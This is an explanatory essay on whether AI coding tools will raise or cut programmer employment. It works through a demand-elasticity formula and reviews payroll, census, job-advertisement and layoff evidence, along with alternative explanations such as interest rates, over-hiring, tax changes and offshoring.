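When programmers work faster, a company can make the same software with fewer of them or more software with the same number. The choice depends largely on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose the accounting-software firm can build features such as the invoice button more cheaply and lowers its price. It may attract so many new customers that it needs extra programmers, or it may attract few because almost every business already has accounting software. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent.

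### A formula for employment

Suppose that AI multiplies each programmer's output by *A*, that programmers' wages are the only cost of making software and stay the same, and that the whole saving reaches customers as lower prices. Let *P* be the price of software, *Q* the amount customers buy and *L* the number of programmers, each as a multiple of its level before AI. If *e* is the price elasticity of demand, then

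$$
\begin{aligned}
P &= 1/A \\
Q &= P^{-e} = A^{e} \\
L &= Q/A = A^{e-1}
\end{aligned}
$$

Microsoft's engineers merged 24% more pull requests after they adopted command-line agents in 2026. If output per programmer rises by the same 24% and the price of software falls in proportion, the price drops by 19%. With a price elasticity of demand of 0.5, customers then buy 11% more software, and employment falls by about 10% because purchases grow less than output per programmer. With an elasticity of 1, purchases also rise by 24% and employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.5, purchases rise by 38% and employment grows by about 11%.

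The elasticity therefore determines whether employment rises or falls, and *A* determines the size of the change. The table shows how much the result depends on what *A* measures. The last three rows use the combined gains that Demirer and colleagues estimated for GitHub developers.

| Measure of output | *A* | Employment if *e* = 0.5 | Employment if *e* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests at Microsoft | 1.24 | −10% | +11% |
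| Releases | 1.3 | −12% | +14% |
| Commits | 2.8 | −40% | +67% |
| Lines of code | 17.3 | −76% | +316% |

Customers buy finished software, so releases are the best of these measures to use in the formula. Someone who used lines of code instead would predict either that three quarters of programmers will lose their jobs or that their number will quadruple.

Employment also depends on how much of the gain the firm passes on to customers. If the accounting firm keeps its price and product unchanged and takes the saving as profit, it sells no more and needs 19% fewer programmers (1/1.24 = 0.81). If it passes on half the gain, so that the price falls by a factor of √1.24, the exponent becomes *e*/2 − 1. An elasticity of 1.5 then gives a 5% fall in employment instead of an 11% rise, and employment grows only if the elasticity is above 2. Passing on the gain matters less when a company writes software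 for its own use, because it keeps the saving and can spend it on more software. Most software engineers work in-house at firms outside the software industry, according to *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026).

The tools also cost money. If they add a share *k* to the cost of each programmer, the price falls only to (1 + *k*)/*A*, and employment becomes

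$$L = \frac{A^{e-1}}{(1+k)^{e}}.$$

At the company with the doubling mandate, Claude Code cost about 3.6% of a developer's monthly pay in April 2026, assuming $150 an hour. With *k* = 0.036 and an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by about 6% instead of 11%. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. An ordinary firm that paid this on top of $1,200 in daily wages would triple its cost per programmer, so output per programmer would have to more than triple before its software became cheaper.

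Finally, the formula treats all programmers alike, so it doesn't show that total employment can grow while beginners find it much harder to get a job. In a firm with 20 juniors and 80 seniors, AI might take over half the juniors' work on each piece of software and help the seniors a little, so that *A* is again 1.24. At an elasticity of 1.5, the firm would make 38% more software with about 111 people. It would employ about 14 juniors, or 31% fewer, and about 98 seniors, or 22% more.

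### How much more software people would buy

Nobody knows the elasticity of demand for software. In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Crane and Soto, economists at the US Federal Reserve, say it is not clear in advance whether cheaper coding will increase or reduce the number of programming jobs. They think it is more likely to create jobs in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products. Employment could therefore fall for a few years even if the long-run elasticity is above 1.

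The best indirect evidence comes from the economist James Bessen's *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs* (2026), which divides US software output, adjusted for price changes, by the number of software developers. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025. Software output grew faster, at about 9.3% a year, so employers needed more developers even though each one produced more.

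If falling costs had caused all of that growth in output, the elasticity would be about 2.4 at the older rate of productivity growth (9.3/3.9) and about 1.6 at the newer one (9.3/6.0). The true figure is probably lower, because people also bought more software for other reasons, such as the spread of smartphones. Bessen considers the result only suggestive because so few years have passed since 2022.

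The elasticity can also change over time. Bessen describes how machines eliminated most of the labour needed to weave cloth in the nineteenth century, yet textile employment grew for decades because lower prices attracted so many new buyers. By the middle of the twentieth century, people already had plenty of clothes, and lower prices no longer increased sales much. A high elasticity can't last forever, because at 1.5 the formula implies that tools that made every programmer a hundred times as productive would multiply the number of programmers by ten.

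Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software is far from saturated. They contrast it with food, where appetite limits demand and machines eliminated most farm jobs. The amount of software has grown about a millionfold since the 1950s. A modern car runs on roughly 100 million lines of code, and people now use AI to build small tools for themselves that nobody would have paid for before. But many of these tools create no work for professional programmers. In phone app stores, new apps have surged but total use has so far not risen, which suggests that parts of the consumer market may already be close to saturation.

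One company's success is also a poor guide to the elasticity of demand for software as a whole. If the accounting firm cuts its price, some of its new customers will come from rivals, who then need fewer programmers. The firm could employ twice as many programmers while the total in the industry stayed the same.

### Programmers and developers in the official figures

US statistics count "computer programmers" separately from "software developers". Roughly, programmers turn someone else's specification into code, while developers also decide how the software should work. In 2022, according to Crane and Soto, programmers made up 0.29% of US employment and developers 1.37%. That is about 460,000 programmers and 2.2 million developers.

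Bessen notes that the number of people with the title of programmer has been falling for decades, so the decline began long before AI coding tools. The number of software developers, however, reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Reports that programming jobs are disappearing can therefore be accurate for programmers, the smaller occupation, while the number of developers grows. Some of the change may also come from employers retitling programmers as developers.

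Crane and Soto avoid this problem by grouping the two occupations with others that need a lot of coding, such as web developers and database administrators. This group, which they call coders, made up about 3.7% of US employment, or 5.8 million jobs, in late 2022. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year from 2015 until ChatGPT's release and by only about 1% a year afterward.

Some of that slowdown could have come from slower growth in the industries that employ coders. Crane and Soto therefore calculate how many coders there would have been if coders had remained the same share of each industry's workforce. If employment at software publishers grows by 2% in a year but the number of coders there doesn't change, industry-wide troubles can't explain the gap, so something must have changed for coders in particular. After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points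 a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before. Over three years, that adds up to roughly 500,000 jobs that would otherwise have existed.

Crane and Soto stress that this doesn't mean AI destroyed 500,000 jobs. Many of the people affected will have found other work, possibly using their coding skills under another job title. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that some may have started their own businesses. The result also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto make the group a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates still show a slowdown, but about half are no longer statistically significant.

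The timing fits AI as a cause reasonably well, since the gap between actual and expected employment widened mainly from mid-2024, when companies had had time to try the tools. However, a statistical test for sudden changes in the trend finds one in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto think the test fails to separate the end of the pandemic from a later change.

A shortfall of about 9% after three years is close to what the formula gives for *A* = 1.24 and an elasticity of 0.5. But firms that raised output per programmer by 10% and kept the whole saving as profit would also need 9% fewer programmers. Employers may also have hired less because they expected gains that hadn't yet arrived. The employment figures alone therefore aren't enough to determine the elasticity.

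### Young workers in the payroll records

The most widely discussed evidence on beginners comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses anonymised records from ADP, a payroll company. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compares employment in each group with its level in November 2022.

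Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

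The shortfall comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed jobs did not lose or leave their jobs more often than before, and their base pay changed little relative to other workers' pay. A firm that wants fewer juniors can choose not to replace those who move on or get promoted, which costs less than dismissing people.

The 19% figure covers many kinds of office work, including customer service, so it doesn't show how many junior programming jobs are missing. The pattern hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer occupations, which makes a slump confined to the technology industry an unlikely explanation for the whole result.

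The study gives some support to the idea that AI replaces junior workers' tasks and helps senior workers. Anthropic publishes data on whether people in each occupation mainly delegate tasks to Claude or work on them with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percentage points more in occupations where delegation was one standard deviation more common. Working with Claude had no clear link with employment in this age group, but it was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers in their forties.

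Occupations more exposed to AI employ more graduates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points and is only borderline significant. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, or it may remove the effect of some other problem that affected graduates.

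The gap is also much smaller in a large census survey, at about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP payroll data. But the two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. These sectors include the contractors and software firms where many programmers work, so the payroll data are probably more reliable for programmers than for the economy as a whole.

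### Whether adopting firms hire fewer juniors

If AI is the cause, junior hiring should have fallen most at firms that use it. Two studies tested this and reached opposite results.

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job building generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done by March 2025. Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms until the end of 2022, then fell about 9% below that trend within six quarters. Senior employment did not fall in this way. As in the payroll study, most of the fall in junior employment came from slower hiring.

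*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of jobs and pay. The workers were in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development. Young people's employment in these occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. As of December 2024, average effects on users' pay and recorded hours were close to zero, and the data rule out average effects above 2%. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks, which may be why their hours didn't change.

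The disagreement likely comes from different definitions of an adopter. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot takes a manager almost no effort, while hiring an AI specialist suggests that the firm plans to reorganise its work. However, a firm that reorganises may cut junior hiring for several reasons, including to free up money for the specialist. Timing doesn't explain the disagreement, because the American decline was already clear by mid-2024.

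Hosseini and Lichtinger find it surprising that the decline began so soon after ChatGPT's release, when the models could do little junior work unaided. They suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over, and that the decline may prove temporary if those expectations were too high. If firms everywhere cut hiring for this reason, whether or not they used AI, comparisons between adopters and other firms would miss part of the effect. Neither study provides much evidence about coding agents, because the Danish records end before agents came into use and the American ones end shortly afterwards.

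### Job advertisements through late 2026

Job advertisements respond faster than employment, and those for software developers have risen since agents arrived. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reports that US advertisements for software developers rose by almost 15% between February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, and mid-2026. Advertisements for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period. Software jobs' share of advertisements also grew in most other large, developed economies, though not in Germany or France.

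Software job advertisements on Indeed rose between May 2025 and May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents are already making programmers unnecessary. But the recovery started from a very low point, and advertisements were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase, and jobs with AI in the title for 37% (some jobs belong to both groups). Less senior roles also grew, accounting for the other 29%, but Indeed doesn't separate beginners from people with a few years' experience.

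Later reports are less encouraging. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026), which draws on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies, concluded in November that demand for engineers had stalled. In December, *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that advertisements for beginner developers had fallen by 27% in four years, while pay for senior developers had jumped. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and the charity Girls Who Code.

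The 27% figure is hard to interpret without a comparison to other developers. The four-year period began just as a hiring boom was ending, and advertisements for all software developers on Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. Beginners may not have done worse than everyone else over the full period. Advertisements are also an imperfect guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention evidence that generative AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less determined to fill.

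### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and offshoring

AI tools spread while several other things were hurting young programmers' job prospects. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Many software companies pay staff today to build products that will earn money years later, and higher rates make this more expensive. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, cites two papers which found that hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall after rates started rising but before ChatGPT's release.

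Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves their estimate almost unchanged, and the gap kept growing after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. They acknowledge that their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on software firms. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested the same explanation differently and found no sign that unexpected changes in interest rates affect junior employment more at adopting firms than at other firms.

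Over-hiring is a stronger explanation for programmers than for other office workers. *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), from the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, shows that software was the only field it examined in which vacancies more than doubled during the 2022 boom. By February 2025, software vacancies were 35% below their level of five years earlier. Pallás points out in *Good Night, and Good Luck* (2026) that the peak came before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto find that total employment in the industries with the most coders is now about where its pre-pandemic growth would have put it. This is consistent with firms hiring too many people and then waiting for natural turnover to correct it.

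A correction for over-hiring should stop once employment is back to normal. In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, returned to its old relative level by November 2022, and has since fallen another 17 points. Over-hiring can explain the return to the old level but not the 17-point fall since then. But these figures cover all exposed occupations, and the boom in software hiring was unusually large, so the correction for programmers may have lasted longer.

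US tax law also changed in 2022. A company that paid a developer $100,000 could previously deduct the whole salary from its taxable income that year. From 2022, it had to spread the deduction over five years, which raised its tax bill in the year it hired someone. Crane and Soto cite one study that found the change reduced research spending and another that found no reduction in companies' own research. They also find a similar slowdown in coder employment in industries that employ relatively few coders, where the tax change should matter less. Young people's employment in exposed jobs also fell in Denmark, under different tax law, which is another reason to doubt that the US tax change explains the slowdown.

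Offshoring is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. If a US company moves programming work to India, coders become a smaller share of its American staff, as they would if AI replaced them. Crane and Soto's adjustment for industries doesn't separate the two causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young people's employment also weakened in AI-exposed jobs that can't be done from home, such as bank teller, so offshoring and remote work can't explain the whole pattern. But almost all programming can be done remotely, so this check is least useful for programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that economists who used online profiles and job advertisements found a much weaker link with AI after adjusting for remote work.

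### Layoffs that companies attributed to AI

Some executives have said that AI let them cut staff. In February 2026, Block, which makes the payment app Cash App, announced 4,000 layoffs. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller and flatter teams possible and pointed to the better models of late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. A data scientist on the Cash App team, who turned down a 75% raise and left, wrote that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity". She could describe only what she had seen, but Narayanan and Kapoor report no measurement from Dorsey that contradicts her.

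Snap, the maker of Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said it generated 65% of the company's new code. As with Anthropic's similar figures, this share doesn't show whether Snap's engineers had become more productive. An activist investor had also been demanding lower costs at Snap, which has lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the cuts were in its augmented-reality division, across many different roles. If Snap had chosen the cuts according to what AI can do, they would probably have fallen on programmers throughout the company.

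Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software, cut 3,000 jobs in May and signed deals with Anthropic and OpenAI at about the same time. The press connected the two, but Intuit's chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI and were aimed at coordination work and excess layers of management.

A company that wanted to prove its case could publish what its engineers delivered before and after they adopted AI, along with figures for a comparison group. The company with the doubling mandate had such records. Its merged pull requests per engineer more than doubled, and its engineering staff grew. This example shows that higher measured output need not lead to layoffs, but one fast-growing firm is not enough to show that AI creates jobs.

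Companies rarely cite AI in official layoff notices. New York State requires companies to give notice of mass layoffs, and in March 2025 it added a box to tick if AI was a cause. None of the more than 160 companies that filed in the first year ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers affected across the state. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, and the notices don't cover jobs that employers decided not to fill. Even so, the filings differ sharply from what some executives tell investors.

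Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, compared with 2% who had made them because of AI already in use. In another survey, 59% of US hiring managers admitted emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial trouble. Expectations of AI may therefore have led to far more job cuts than AI itself has.

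### The case for more programmers and the case for fewer

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for programmers to hold up or grow. They divide software work into deciding what to build, building it, and taking responsibility for the result. AI has sped up the building, but people still have to understand customers' needs and answer for mistakes. If software becomes cheaper to make and every product still needs people to specify and check it, more software means more jobs. Demirer's advice to make teams smaller is compatible with this view because, as Eastwood reports, firms could keep all their developers and run more teams on more projects.

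This argument is weakest in assuming that people will keep doing the checking. At the company with the doubling mandate, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests as volume grew. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can insist on human accountability through law and professional norms. That seems realistic for banking or medical software, but less so for an internal dashboard or a shopping app, where a mistake does little harm and a competitor may skip the review.

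Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within one to five years. The payroll data to June 2026 show no widespread loss of jobs, so if the prediction is right, most of the job losses are still to come.

A more moderate pessimistic case is that employment falls without mass layoffs, which happens whenever output per programmer grows faster than demand. Bessen, who expects more developer jobs in the near future, accepts that employment could fall if people no longer wanted new or better software, or if AI could make it without human labour. In his figures, output per developer has been growing faster since 2022. If that growth overtook the 9.3% annual growth in software output, the number of developers would shrink even in a fast-growing market.

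Beginners have the most reason to worry, because the two sides disagree least about their prospects. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic only about total demand and expect large differences between engineers, including by seniority. Juniors have traditionally learned the trade on small, well-specified tasks, which are also the easiest to give to an AI agent. An employer that assigns those tasks to AI saves money at once, but a few years later it will have fewer experienced people who can judge what the agents produce. Each firm can hope to hire seniors from competitors that still train beginners, so no firm has much reason to pay to train its own.
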